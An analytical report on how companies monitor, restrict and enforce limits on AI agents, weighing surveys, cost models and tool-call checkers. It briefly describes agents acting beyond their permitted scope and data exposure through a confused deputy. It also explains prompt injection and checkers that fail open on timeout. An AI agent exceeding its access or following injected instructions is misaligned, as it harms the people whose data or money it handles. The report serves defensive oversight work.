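| All products (22) | 50% | 0% | 36% | 41% |

The table includes only products with full coverage, but partial coverage is much more common. Counting both raises the overall figures to 86% for individual agents, 82% for human oversight and 91% for fleet operation, but only to 14% for interaction between agents. Just three products, from Fiddler AI, Orq.ai and Invariant Labs, had any coverage of that interaction.

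Monitoring tools still lack a way to catch errors that spread between agents. Suppose the retailer adds a delivery agent that writes notes in customer files, which the refund agent also reads. The delivery agent wrongly records a parcel as lost, and the refund agent pays the customer. A monitor that watches only the refund agent will approve the payment because the file supports it. To catch the mistake, the monitor would have to track which agents rely on one another's notes and detect when an error passes between them.

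Telukunta and colleagues counted a product as having full coverage if its documentation described at least one mechanism from each layer. They did not test whether the mechanisms worked. They also drew up the list of mechanisms themselves, and a product with nothing on that list might still catch the false note, for example by comparing it with the delivery company's data.

The lack of full coverage for interactions between agents matters more to some companies than to others. Telukunta and colleagues classified 62 documented agent failures by the first layer that could have stopped them, and only seven fell under interaction. That rule favours the individual-agent layer, so interactions probably played a part in more than seven. Still, a retailer with one refund agent can get most of what it needs from existing products. It will probably have to buy more than one, though, because the usual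 combination of a guardrail product and an observability platform provides very little human oversight.

### Signs that spending is catching up

Companies say they want monitoring. In a survey by Monte Carlo, 73% of enterprises said they would not release an agent without monitoring and alerts, and 63.4% named the lack of monitoring as a main barrier to using more AI, according to TechIntelPro's *Monte Carlo Launches Agent Observability for AI Reliability* (2026). Monte Carlo published the figures to launch a monitoring product, but if they are even roughly right, sellers of agents have a commercial reason to improve monitoring, because customers are holding back without it.

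A survey of buyers is somewhat more informative. Futurum's *Enterprises Prioritize Agent Observability Before They've Deployed Agents* (2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 139 decision-makers about their priorities when choosing an observability platform. AI observability was a priority for 37.4%, agent observability for 30.9%, and ordinary infrastructure monitoring for 20.1%. Futurum takes this as evidence that companies are investing before agents cause trouble.

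The survey supports a weaker conclusion, that there was some demand for agent observability at a time when, by Futurum's account, few companies had agents running at scale. About seven in ten respondents did not pick it. With 139 respondents, the margin of error on the 30.9% who did is about eight percentage points either way, even if the sample was random. The press release also ranks cost optimisation above agent observability, although its percentage is lower, at 30.2%. Respondents were choosing among features of a platform, so their answers indicate what they would like it to do, but not whether they will spend more.

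Sellers have responded quickly. AWS has added evaluations and policy checks to its agent service, and Snowflake has announced a private preview of its product. Grafana Labs' *How to build a trust platform for your agent*, from July 2026, shows customers how to use the company's Agent Observability product. Investors and larger software companies are also putting money into these tools. Digital Applied reports that the database company ClickHouse acquired Langfuse in January 2026, and that Braintrust, which makes an evaluation and monitoring platform, raised $80 million in February.

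Acquisitions can help customers by putting agent monitoring inside a product they already use, but the new owner may have different plans for the tool. *AI Agent Observability, Evaluation & Governance*, a blogger's review of the market, reports that only a third of teams are satisfied with their observability and evaluation tools, and that these are the lowest-rated parts of the AI software they use.

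The research firm Gartner forecasts that 60% of engineering teams will use AI evaluation and observability platforms by 2028, up from 18% in 2025, according to a report summary on Splunk's website. Companies themselves are even more optimistic. Under30CEO's *AI Agent Monitoring Gap* reports that 44% of those in New Relic's 2026 survey monitored their agentic systems and 77% expected to do so within a year.

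### When it pays to wait

A company that expects better tools may be right to put off buying. Suppose a full monitoring system built today has a 60% chance of needing a €300,000 rebuild, because the trace format changes or the supplier drops the product. By waiting a year for the tools to settle, the company avoids an expected cost of €180,000, but it bears a year of losses from failures that the system would have prevented. Waiting saves money only if those losses, minus the cost of running the system for the year, are less than €180,000.

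Anthropic's misuse classifiers illustrate the real risk of building too early. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the extra computation the classifiers required from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and reserving the heavier analysis for whatever looked risky. A company that had copied the earlier design would have had good reason to replace it.

But the calculation is too favourable to waiting, because it assumes that next year's system will never need a rebuild. If the chance only falls from 60% to 40%, waiting saves an expected €60,000. More generally, a company should wait only when

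L < (p₀ − p₁)R,

where L is the year's preventable loss after running costs, p₀ is the chance that a system built now will need a rebuild, p₁ is the same chance for a system built in a year, and R is the cost of the rebuild. A company that ignores p₁ can repeat the first calculation every January and never buy anything.

Harm to people outside the company distorts the decision further. Suppose the system would prevent €400,000 of losses in the year, after running costs, and the company would receive 30% of that benefit. Its own saving would be €120,000, less than the €180,000 it expects to save by waiting, so it waits. The company and everyone else together lose €400,000 of benefit to save €180,000. The company would build immediately only if its share were above 45%. Its decision looks to outsiders like sensible caution about immature tools, and the managers may sincerely describe it that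 way.

The company could also build part of the system now. OpenTelemetry cites avoiding lock-in as a reason for a common format, so traces in that format should survive a change of supplier better than traces in a supplier's own format. If recording these traces and adding a few fixed rules costs €40,000 for the year, needs no rebuild, and prevents €100,000 of the company's own losses, the company gains €60,000. If the full system would save €150,000 after running costs, building it now has an expected loss of €30,000 once the risk of a rebuild is included, so the small system is better than either building the full one now or building nothing.

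Srikumar and Nguyen recommend a similar first step. They advise companies to start before the industry agrees on a format, keeping meaningful logs but not every reasoning step, and monitoring high-stakes agents most heavily. They also say that monitoring always costs more to build after a breach than before one. "Always" is probably too strong, as the classifiers show, but the claim is easier to defend for basic records, because a company cannot go back and record last year's runs.

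### Whether weak demand keeps the tools immature

Low spending could cause immature tools as well as result from them. Sellers improve the features customers pay for, and current products look as if customers have mostly paid for help running agents. Eight of the nine observability platforms that Telukunta and colleagues examined fully covered fleet operation, which includes speed, errors and cost. These matter to the deployer whether or not anyone else is harmed.

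Customers also lack monitoring of interactions between agents. Telukunta and colleagues also scored 35 publicly described deployments and found no sign of it in any. Some of the 35 belonged to large technology companies. If such companies badly wanted this monitoring and could not buy it, at least a few would probably have built it and said so publicly. The scoring counted monitoring as absent if a description did not mention it, so private systems may exist. But the result is what one would expect if few companies had yet felt the need.

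Technical difficulty better explains why companies have trouble judging whether an agent behaved correctly. The blog post *Everyone Bought AI Observability. Nobody Owns Agent Behavior* divides the market into infrastructure records, developer tools, security and automatic repair, and argues that none of these covers correct behaviour despite a wave of acquisitions. There seems to be demand for tools that do. In Splunk's 2026 survey of 2,050 IT and engineering staff, reported in IT-Online's *Avoid the hidden costs of AI agents* (2026), 56% said they could not measure things like the quality of a model's responses. Mirto and colleagues explain that instructions such as "act helpfully" or "escalate appropriately" are incomplete and depend on the situation, so a tester has no exact standard to apply. The retailer's refund rules are much more precise, which should make its agent one of the easier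 ones to check.

Other answers in the same survey have little to do with technology. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* reports that 38% of respondents had no clearly defined owner for AI monitoring, and that 42% said their main difficulty was that another team was responsible for it. IT-Online adds that 87% called AI monitoring a priority, while 54% had no clear business outcome tied to it. Better tools won't settle which department should pay for monitoring. Splunk sells monitoring, so it has an interest in making the general problem look large, but it benefits less obviously from answers that point to problems in the customer's own organisation.

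Legal duties may also increase spending. Under30CEO reports that financial companies in New Relic's survey gave security, governance, risk and compliance as their top reason for investing in observability. The question covered all kinds of software, so the answers are only indirect evidence about agents. Still, if banks buy because of regulation, better tools alone may do little to raise spending at retailers, which face fewer rules.

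### The lesson from cybersecurity

Srikumar and Nguyen compare agent monitoring with cybersecurity, where companies had decades to develop shared tools, standards and expertise. Some of that work can be reused for agents. Security teams learned to watch the riskiest systems most closely, and to record a sample of network traffic, perhaps one packet in 1,000, when recording all of it was impractical.

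Sampling can reveal a change in the general pattern of an agent's work, but a small sample misses most individual mistakes. If the retailer checked one in 1,000 of its 10,000 monthly refunds, it would look at ten. With 200 wrong refunds a month, it would expect to find one about every five months. Agent monitoring needs some methods of its own for mistakes that are individually serious and hard to undo.

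Cybersecurity today is not a very encouraging example of what happens after tools mature. IBM's *Observability in the agentic era* cites a report by the security company Vectra that security teams receive an average of 4,500 alerts a day and can respond to only about a third. Srikumar and Nguyen add that 71% of the staff in security operations centres report burnout. Companies still had to pay people to act on what better detection found. Having a good tool available also didn't guarantee its use, as with the secure internet protocols that Anderson and Moore described. The precedent gives much more reason to hope that agent monitoring will improve than to think that companies will then buy enough of it.

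Companies are also deploying more agents while the tools develop, so the number of unmonitored agents can grow even as coverage improves. If a company monitors 40 of its 100 agents this year and 150 of its 300 next year, its coverage rises from 40% to 50%, but the number of unmonitored agents grows from 60 to 150. Full coverage may be far off. Gartner also forecasts that 40% of organisations deploying AI will have dedicated observability tools by 2028, as reported in IT-Online's *Observability tools to monitor AI on the rise* (2026).

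## The view that limited monitoring is often the sensible choice

An agent can be safe without monitoring. If an agent summarises documents for an employee who reads each summary before using it, an expensive alert system would have little to catch. On this view, many deployers already spend about the right amount on monitoring, because they gave their agents narrow jobs and kept people closely involved.

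### How much freedom agents had in 2025

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 306 people who build agents and interviews with 20 teams, conducted between April and November 2025. Its main results cover the 86 surveyed systems that were in production or pilot use. Of these agents, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% for fewer than five. People, such as subject experts or users, were the main check on the agent's work in 74% of cases, and a second model judged the work in 52%, usually alongside a person.

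In 16 of the 20 interviews, the team had decided the order of the agent's tasks in advance. One agent, which helps clinicians get insurance approval for treatments, looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. It does each task by itself but can't choose different ones. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so inside a sandbox.

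The percentages come from only 60 answers about the number of steps and 31 about the methods of checking. Even random samples of those sizes would have margins of error of about 12 and 15 percentage points, and these weren't random, because Pan and colleagues recruited people through Berkeley events and their own professional networks. The interviews are more persuasive because the teams explained their reasons. They had given up some of the agent's capabilities to get behaviour they could rely on.

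A task with few steps can still have high stakes, though. The retailer's agent can wrongly pay out €180 with only three tool calls, and 69% of the agents in the survey retrieved confidential data. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed also put the quality of the work ahead of security.

Companies were similarly cautious in a larger 2026 survey by the consultancy Bain & Company. Of the 951 companies surveyed, only 7% were running fully autonomous agents in production. Another 38% required human approval, and 32% let agents act within guardrails and pass exceptions to a person. Bain calls human oversight of consequential decisions the right approach for now, but companies might abandon it to meet savings targets. Among those that reached their targets, 50% had agents at the guardrails level or above, compared with 38% of those that fell short. A company that justified its agents by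 assuming full automation has a financial reason to remove human review.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of millions of interactions, estimated that 73% of agents' tool calls had a person involved in some way and that only 0.8% of actions were irreversible. If those estimates are roughly right, a company could watch the irreversible actions closely and mostly leave the others alone. That can still be a lot of actions to watch, since 0.8% of a million is 8,000. The share may also be low because of the kind of work agents were doing. Software engineering made up nearly half of the activity, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, and programmers can test code before they use it.

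### How much security spending pays for itself

The economists' version of this view comes from Gordon and Loeb's *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), which is about how much a company should spend to protect a set of information. They suggested that the same reasoning could apply to other assets, so a costly failure by an agent can be treated like a security breach.

In their model, L is the company's loss if the failure happens, adjusted for the chance that the threat arises at all. The probability of failure without extra security is v, so the expected loss is vL. The company spends an extra amount z, which lowers the probability to S(z, v). Its net benefit is

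[v − S(z, v)]L − z.

Gordon and Loeb assume that each further euro lowers the probability by less than the one before. The company should therefore keep spending until the last euro saves exactly one euro of expected loss:

−(∂S/∂z) × L = 1.

Take a company with L = €10 million and v = 0.2, which gives an expected loss of €2 million. Let the probability after spending be v/(az + 1), where a measures how well the spending works. With a = 0.00001, the first €100,000 halves the probability from 20% to 10%, and the next €100,000 lowers it only to 6.7%. The condition above becomes

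vaL/(az + 1)² = 1, so z = (√(vaL) − 1)/a = (√20 − 1)/0.00001 ≈ €347,000.

| Extra spending | Probability of failure | Remaining expected loss | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | 20% | €2,000,000 | €2,000,000 |
| €100,000 | 10% | €1,000,000 | €1,100,000 |
| €347,000 | 4.5% | €447,000 | €794,000 |
| €1,000,000 | 1.8% | €182,000 | €1,182,000 |

The best budget is about 17% of the expected loss, and the company knowingly accepts a 4.5% chance of losing €10 million. Any additional spending would cost the company more than it saved, though an outsider who saw only the remaining risk might call this under-investment.

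The same formula supports spending nothing extra on low-stakes agents. With a = 0.00001, the best extra spending is zero whenever the expected loss is €100,000 or less. If the loss is €80,000, even the first euro spent saves only 80 cents. The formula covers only spending beyond the company's existing security, so it doesn't justify running an agent with no records at all.

Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that the best level of spending is at most 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. They proved this for two classes of functions, v/(αz + 1)^β and v^(αz + 1), where α and β describe how well security spending works. The example belongs to the first class with β = 1, where the limit is 25%.

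In the second class, very vulnerable information is so expensive to protect that the company should sometimes not try. With α = 0.00001 and L = $400,000, the company should spend nothing if v is below about 0.1 or above about 0.7. For agents, this suggests that monitoring may be the wrong remedy when an agent fails most of the time. The company would do better to narrow the agent's job or withdraw the agent.

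The 37% ceiling does not always hold. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed a case that satisfies all the original assumptions but in which the best spending approaches 50% of the expected loss. Relaxing one technical assumption can bring it close to 100%. Willemson also saw no reason to believe that real risks follow either of the two classes.

A manager needs to know a to use the formula, and less effective monitoring can either raise or lower the best budget. If monitoring in the example were ten times less effective, the best budget would rise from €347,000 to about €414,000, but if it were a hundred times less effective, the best budget would be zero. A company that hasn't measured how many failures its monitoring prevents therefore can't use the model to justify either a small budget or a large one.

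The model also leaves out external harm, because L is only the loss the company bears. If customers stood to lose another €10 million from the same failure, the best budget for the company and its customers combined would be about €532,000. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a later guide to the model, describes an extension that adds these external losses. The original model excludes catastrophic losses, so it is of little use for agents that could cause one.

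### Limits by design in place of monitoring

Gordon and Loeb assume that no amount of spending makes a failure impossible. Willemson objected that some threats can be removed completely, and limits built into an agent's design can do this. If the retailer takes away its agent's refund tool, the agent can't issue a wrong refund, and nobody needs to check its refunds. The retailer makes this change once, while it pays for monitoring every month, and the limit also works at night, when nobody is reading alerts.

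The teams Pan and colleagues interviewed used several such limits. An agent that investigates technical faults can write bug reports for engineers but can't change the live system. Other agents write their changes in a sandbox, where fixed rules check them before they reach the real product. One company gives its agent only the access its user already has. Several teams launched agents for their own employees first, because mistakes there do less damage and experts are nearby to correct them.

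Limits can also reduce the number of approvals. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes agents that have explicit security policies and need a person's approval only when a proposed action doesn't comply. The paper measures the benefit by the number of approvals needed in successful tasks and the share of tasks an agent can complete within a given number of approvals. For the retailer, a policy might allow refunds under €50 when the delivery company has confirmed the loss, and send all others to a reviewer. However, this way of measuring the benefit assumes that the person would approve the remaining requests, so it reflects the reviewer's workload but not the quality of the reviewer's decisions.

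Limits also remove useful work. The retailer's agent loses €12,000 a month on wrong refunds, but if each of its 10,000 automatic refunds saves €2 in staff time, the tool still brings a net gain of €8,000. Removing the tool would give up that gain, while adding the second model, which saves €6,000 more than it costs, would raise it to €14,000. Limits are therefore the better choice for powers the agent rarely needs, but monitoring is often worth buying for powers that earn the company money.

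### Matching monitoring to risk

Most deployers have some agents that need close monitoring and others that don't. Partnership on AI suggests deciding how closely to monitor an agent by the stakes of its actions, whether anyone can reverse them, and what its design lets it do. Scheduling meetings is low-stakes, for example, while handling financial data or changing critical code is high-stakes. An agent with a fixed set of tools needs less monitoring than one that chooses and combines tools as it goes and remembers earlier sessions. Partnership on AI notes that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, which is a good reason not to monitor every agent fully.

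Gartner offers a more detailed scheme, described in IT-Online's *Uniform governance across AI agents will lead to their failure* (2026).

| Level | What the agent may do | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Read chosen data and show the result to one user | Restricted access, usage logs, basic tests |
| Advise | Draft and recommend, while people take every action | The same, plus accuracy tests and training for users |
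| Act with approval | Act after a person approves each action | Approval records, security tests, a plan for incidents |
| Act autonomously | Act within limits, while people review exceptions | Continuous monitoring, automatic shutdown, quick reversal |

Gartner argues that excessive control is also risky. If a company puts heavy controls on simple agents, projects slow down and employees start building agents without permission. The company could then know less about what its agents are doing, despite spending more on monitoring.

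*Minimal Oversight* (2026) turns the same idea into a timetable for human review. If T is the longest time that one step of the agent's work can safely run without a person, someone must review that step at least once every T. The company chooses the cheapest timetable that meets this minimum for every step. If order lookups can run for 30 days and refunds for one day, a reviewer checks lookups once a month and refunds daily. T is longer for simple work by capable, stable models, and shorter where quality requirements are strict. T is also longer when observations are more frequent, so a company with better records can review less often. A company with a new agent and few records would have to guess T.

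Individual programmers already adjust their attention in this way. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly use coding agents. One, who works on software that other teams depend on, reads and approves every line. Another lets the agent "run wild" on prototypes, where the design doesn't matter. The developers seldom watched the agents work. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this was because the developers gave agents small tasks, which finished quickly and were fairly easy to check afterwards.

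These schemes depend on whose risk the company counts. The retailer might class an agent that only answers delivery questions as low-risk, even though it can reveal a customer's address to a stranger. Gartner's lightest level still restricts data access for this reason.

### Agents have more freedom now

Dhanorkar and colleagues held their interviews in July and August 2025, and Pan and colleagues finished collecting data that November. Companies have since given agents more authority. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) reports an October survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, in which 70% said they let AI make decisions and take actions that would have required human approval a year earlier. About three in ten would let an agent investigate a security problem or change a live system with nobody checking its work.

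In November, Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) reported on a survey of 3,600 managers at companies with revenue above $500 million. For each of five kinds of AI, more than half said their systems could act within defined rules without routine review, or finish whole processes with no human approval. The figure for chatbots and virtual agents was 59%.

The November survey conflicts with Bain's 7% less than it seems to, because an agent that acts within rules and passes on exceptions would count in the survey, while Bain put it in a separate category of 32%. The November figures also include older kinds of automation and reflect what managers believed their teams were running. The 70% figure is better evidence of a change because respondents were comparing two years.

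*Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (EY, 2026), the newest survey, covers 1,754 senior leaders and reports that 83% of organisations use agents for lower-risk internal tasks such as searching documents. But 41% let agents make or approve material business decisions, 21% let them start financial transactions, and 19% let them sign and execute contracts. An organisation counts the same whether one or fifty of its hundred agents have these powers, so a typical agent may still be fairly harmless.

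Anthropic's February figures also suggest that the most independent agents are changing the most. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest uninterrupted runs of its coding agent, Claude Code, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds. Staufer and colleagues found that six of 30 products had business agents that can start when an email arrives or a database changes and finish without any human involvement. Four of the 30 agents could run autonomously but had no documented way to stop them.

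The case for light monitoring still holds for agents that read documents or make a few reversible changes. It is much harder to make for the growing number of agents that can make payments, sign documents or change live systems. A company that set its monitoring budget when all its agents needed approval should recalculate it, because both v and L have probably risen.

### Limits that miss the failure

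Srikumar and Nguyen's objection, that limits cover only the failures a company can predict, becomes stronger as agents combine more tools. The security company Salt surveyed more than 380 security and technology staff, and 77% said their agents link actions across tools and other agents in sequences that no single team designed, according to ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own*. Such a sequence can do harm even when each action is within its limit. For example, the retailer's agent has permission to read a customer's order and to write to customers, which is enough for it to send one customer's address to another customer.

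Some companies limit their agents' access less than they believe or intend. In a survey of 202 technology and security leaders for the security company Cequence, 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed. Yet only 32.7% gave agents the minimum access for the task, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*. In the October survey reported by Help Net Security, most respondents agreed that restricting access matters more than predicting every threat. But when they named their two main controls, only a quarter chose a precise definition of what the agent may do, making it the least common choice. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio explained that companies plan to tighten an agent's permissions once they understand it better, but rarely do.

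Cequence, Salt and Illumio all sell security products. Their findings also partly support better limits, since an agent can act outside its intended scope only if the company left it the means to do so. But limits by design depend on some monitoring, at least at the start, because a company needs records to find out which permissions an agent uses and which it could lose without harm.

### What human approval catches

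The figures from Pan and colleagues and from Bain are reassuring only if the person who approves an action would notice a bad one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of this. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work with the coding agent, which asked permission before running commands. Partway through, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% caught it early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

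The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the results to justify replacing most approval requests with its automatic check. But its data from real use are consistent with the results. Users approve 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with approvals switched off. Most requests are probably harmless, so the 97% figure is weak evidence by itself. The stronger evidence is that the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so people seem to think about occasional large decisions and click through frequent small ones.

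Some of the 17 developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues took shortcuts when checking an agent's work. They read the agent's plan and assumed it had followed the plan, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or only glanced over the results. Others trusted the agent most in the areas they knew least about, including one who released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. Twelve of the 17 worked for the same technology company, so the study doesn't establish how common these shortcuts are. The shortcuts make sense for small tasks but are riskier when the agent works for hours and the developer has far more to read.

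Some of the companies in Bain's 38% may therefore have agents that are autonomous in practice. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) says that an agent at a bank or similar firm has more autonomy than official policy allows if people approve its requests as a formality. It recommends tracking how long reviewers take and how often they change or reject a request, as well as planting incorrect proposals in the queue and blocking them before they take effect. If the retailer planted 20 wrong refunds a month and its reviewers approved 15, it would know that human approval was stopping only about a quarter of the mistakes.

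A company could respond by asking people to approve fewer, larger decisions and checking routine actions automatically. Anthropic has moved towards this approach, although it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems. The approach reduces human work but requires more automated monitoring and enforcement, so it weakens the case for a small budget. It may also let the company delegate more to agents. EY found that 6% of organisations could monitor, detect and recover from errors across most or all of their agents. Of these, 54% trusted agents to carry out financial transactions without prior approval, compared with 33% of the others. EY cautions that this is only a correlation, and organisations that trust their agents more may have invested more in everything around them.

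## The view that money goes to recording agents instead of stopping them

A company can spend a lot on monitoring and still let bad actions through. The retailer's check on refunds costs €3,000 a month and saves €9,000 if the second model reads them before payment. If the model reads them an hour after payment, and the retailer recovers one in ten of the wrong payments it finds, the check saves only €900 and the retailer loses €2,100. The budget and the alerts are the same in both cases. On this view, too many companies check actions only after they happen, and spending more on the same kind of monitoring would do little to help.

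Cruz strictly applies the distinction between recording and intervening. The VIGIL system reads agents' logs, detects failures and triggers repairs, but Cruz doesn't count it as real intervention because it acts after the failure.

### What happens at a tool call

The model in an agent writes a structured request, such as one to refund €620 on a particular order, and ordinary software carries it out. Enforcement happens between those two steps, when a checker intercepts the request, compares it with a rule, and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review.

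Before an agent built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio runs a tool, Copilot Studio sends the planned call to Defender, Microsoft's security product, along with the results of earlier steps and details about the user. Defender then allows or blocks the call (Microsoft, 2026). Amazon's version, which left its trial phase in March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026), sits in a gateway between the agent and its tools. It blocks any call that no rule permits, and any call that a rule forbids, even if other rules permit it (AWS, *Understanding Cedar policies*).

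Both checkers run outside the agent. Help Net Security points out that a list of permitted actions enforced from outside holds even when the agent misbehaves, whereas instructions built into the AI work only when the AI follows them.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, offer a small language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger (the event that activates it), a check (the condition to test) and an enforcement (the response). Their example is an agent that someone asks to send $100 to Bob. If Bob isn't a verified family member, the agent has to ask before paying. If the retailer let its agent propose refunds above €500, it could write a similar rule:

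```
rule @inspect_large_refund
trigger issue_refund
check amount_above(500)
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The retailer would have to supply the code behind `amount_above` and send confirmation requests to an employee. AgentSpec's `user_inspection` asks the agent's user to confirm, which makes sense for people sending their own money, but here the user is the customer who wants the refund. AgentSpec's other responses are to stop the run, carry out a preset action, or make the model reconsider.

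To catch a large refund split into smaller ones, the retailer could test the running total instead, since an AgentSpec condition can use earlier steps in a run. But if the customer comes back the next day, the total has to come from the order database. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and identified the lack of limits on the combined effect of many actions as one of the main open gaps.

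Wang and colleagues found that checking a condition in rules of this kind took under three milliseconds, while their coding agent took about 25 seconds per task. Their handwritten rules intercepted more than 90% of the coding agent's unsafe programs and all the hazardous actions of a household robot agent. But they wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they then tested. The result is therefore good evidence that a checker can reliably stop a known danger, but little evidence that it can stop unknown ones.

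### Permission to use a tool

The refund tool accepts the agent's requests because the agent holds a credential, a kind of digital key. The credential proves which program sent the request, but not that the retailer would approve this particular refund. Surapani and colleagues call this difference an authorisation gap. They say a checker should determine whether the right person delegated this specific action, for this task and in this context.

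Ordinary software has the same gap, but an agent widens it by choosing its own actions on behalf of many people. A retailer may give its agent access to every order, because any customer might ask about one. If a customer asks for someone else's order and the agent passes the request on, the database returns the order because the agent's credential is valid. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that an agent at Meta passed every identity check in March 2026 and still exposed sensitive data to employees who weren't authorized to see it.

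Surapani and colleagues put prompt injection in the same category. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in text that the agent reads. The sender of a malicious email can thus use the agent to act with the authority of the person it works for. A checker therefore needs evidence from a source other than the agent. Ferrando (2026) writes in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* that a model's statement that someone approved an action is not evidence of approval.

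Most companies in the Cequence survey don't check an agent's authority when it acts. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* reports that 34.2% do, while 37.6% rely on periodic policy reviews and 21.3% on standing permissions. A periodic review can remove a permission the agent no longer needs, but it can't judge a particular action, such as a refund. Infosecurity Magazine reported that 32.2% of companies in the same survey could contain an out-of-scope action within minutes.

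### When the checker itself fails

A checker can crash or answer too late, so the company has to decide in advance whether the agent's action then goes ahead without a verdict (failing open) or is stopped (failing closed). In September 2025, Copilot Studio gave an outside checker one second to respond and then assumed approval, according to Visual Studio Magazine (2025). Directions on Microsoft (2025) described the same behaviour that November. A company that had paid for enforcement therefore had none whenever its checker took longer than a second. The security vendor Pangea says in its documentation that Copilot Studio now applies whichever error behaviour the customer configures.

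Pangea also documents a less obvious failure, in which a customer pays for enforcement but gets only a record. Copilot Studio can only allow or block a whole tool call. So if the customer sets a Pangea rule to alter the call, for example by removing a card number from a message, the rule only reports the problem and the call goes ahead unaltered.

Failing open is sometimes reasonable. If the retailer's checker times out on 50 of its 10,000 monthly refunds, and 2% of refunds are wrong, failing open lets through about one wrong payment of €60. Failing closed would hold up 49 honest customers to stop it. But an agent that pays €50,000 supplier invoices should fail closed. The refund calculation assumes that timeouts happen at random, which is false if a fraudster can slow the checker down on purpose.

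Ferrando proves that blocking prevents all unsafe effects under demanding conditions. Every action with an effect, including those that another program triggers, must pass through a checkpoint. The checkpoint must reject every unsafe action before it happens, and if the checkpoint fails, the action must be blocked too. The system must also check and complete actions one at a time. Otherwise two €150 refunds on a €200 order can arrive together, and both pass because the retailer hasn't yet paid either.

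The checker also has to distinguish attempts from completed actions. Suppose the agent tries to refund €250 on that €200 order, and the checker blocks it. The agent then tries the correct amount, €180. A checker that adds up attempts gets €430 and blocks the correct refund too. The log should keep both attempts for later study, but the limit should count only money that left the account.

### What VentureBeat found in spring 2026

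The best-known evidence for this view is a VentureBeat survey from early 2026. VentureBeat divided agent security into three stages. In the first, observe, a company logs what its agents do. In the second, enforce, it gives each agent its own narrow permissions and requires approval for actions that change data. In the third, isolate, it runs agents in sandboxes that limit the damage when the other controls fail. VentureBeat concluded that companies were stuck at the first stage while their agents already needed the third.

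The survey covered 108 companies with at least 100 employees, in three waves between January and March.

| | January (38 companies) | February (50) | March (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring's share of security budgets | not published | 24% | 45% |
| Ranked auditability a top concern | 50% | 28% | 65% |
| Reported flat AI security budgets | 7.9% | 16% | 20% |

VentureBeat explains the first row by saying that early movers shifted money into enforcement and sandboxes in February, and that monitoring then "snapped back". The samples are too small to support this. The waves add up to 108, so VentureBeat apparently asked different companies each month, and a change may only reflect who answered. It is also unclear whether the percentages are average shares of budgets. They correspond to exactly 12 of 50 companies and 9 of 20, so they may instead be the share of companies that put monitoring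 first. If so, the rise of 21 percentage points has a margin of error of about 25 points even for random samples, and there may have been no rise.

VentureBeat calls the March wave of its survey only directional. More than half of the companies were in technology or software, and four (3.7%) were retailers. VentureBeat also describes monitoring without enforcement, and enforcement without isolation, as the most common security architecture in production, but most of the survey figures it published are about budgets, priorities and fears.

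The share of respondents who ranked preventing unauthorised actions as their top capability priority was steadier, at between 68% and 72% in every wave. Companies apparently want to stop such actions, whatever they have bought so far.

VentureBeat's later surveys suggest that enforcement has become fairly common. VentureBeat's *Agentic security* reports that two-thirds of companies enforce narrow permissions while agents run, but only about a fifth isolate their most critical agents. The two-thirds figure is compatible with the 34.2% in the Cequence survey, because a company can restrict an agent to the refund tool without checking each refund. But results continued to swing widely from month to month. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that in July, 75% of companies with autonomous agents allowed some changes to live systems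 on automated evaluation alone, or planned to within a year, compared with 56% in August.

Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), a larger survey commissioned by the security company Token Security, asked 418 IT and security professionals more directly what their companies do when an agent exceeds its scope. According to The Paypers' *CSA survey finds that 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*, 38% require human approval, 24% require a log entry and 11% block the action automatically. Requiring approval is also a form of enforcement, so about half of the respondents hold or block such actions, twice as many as only log them. This is evidence against the claim that companies mostly just record what agents do, although a company can only hold an action if it recognises in time that the action is out of scope.

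### Why companies may prefer records

Recording is easier to add than rules, partly because a company can start recording before it has decided what its agent should be allowed to do, which it must decide before it can write a rule. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio told Help Net Security that this decision is hard for a new agent and that "no one wants to disrupt the workflow" that made it useful. The software can also limit enforcement. Ferrando's own system can observe many internal steps of an agent built with the LangGraph framework, but it can hold only certain operations, such as calls to tools that the deployer has wrapped in a guard.

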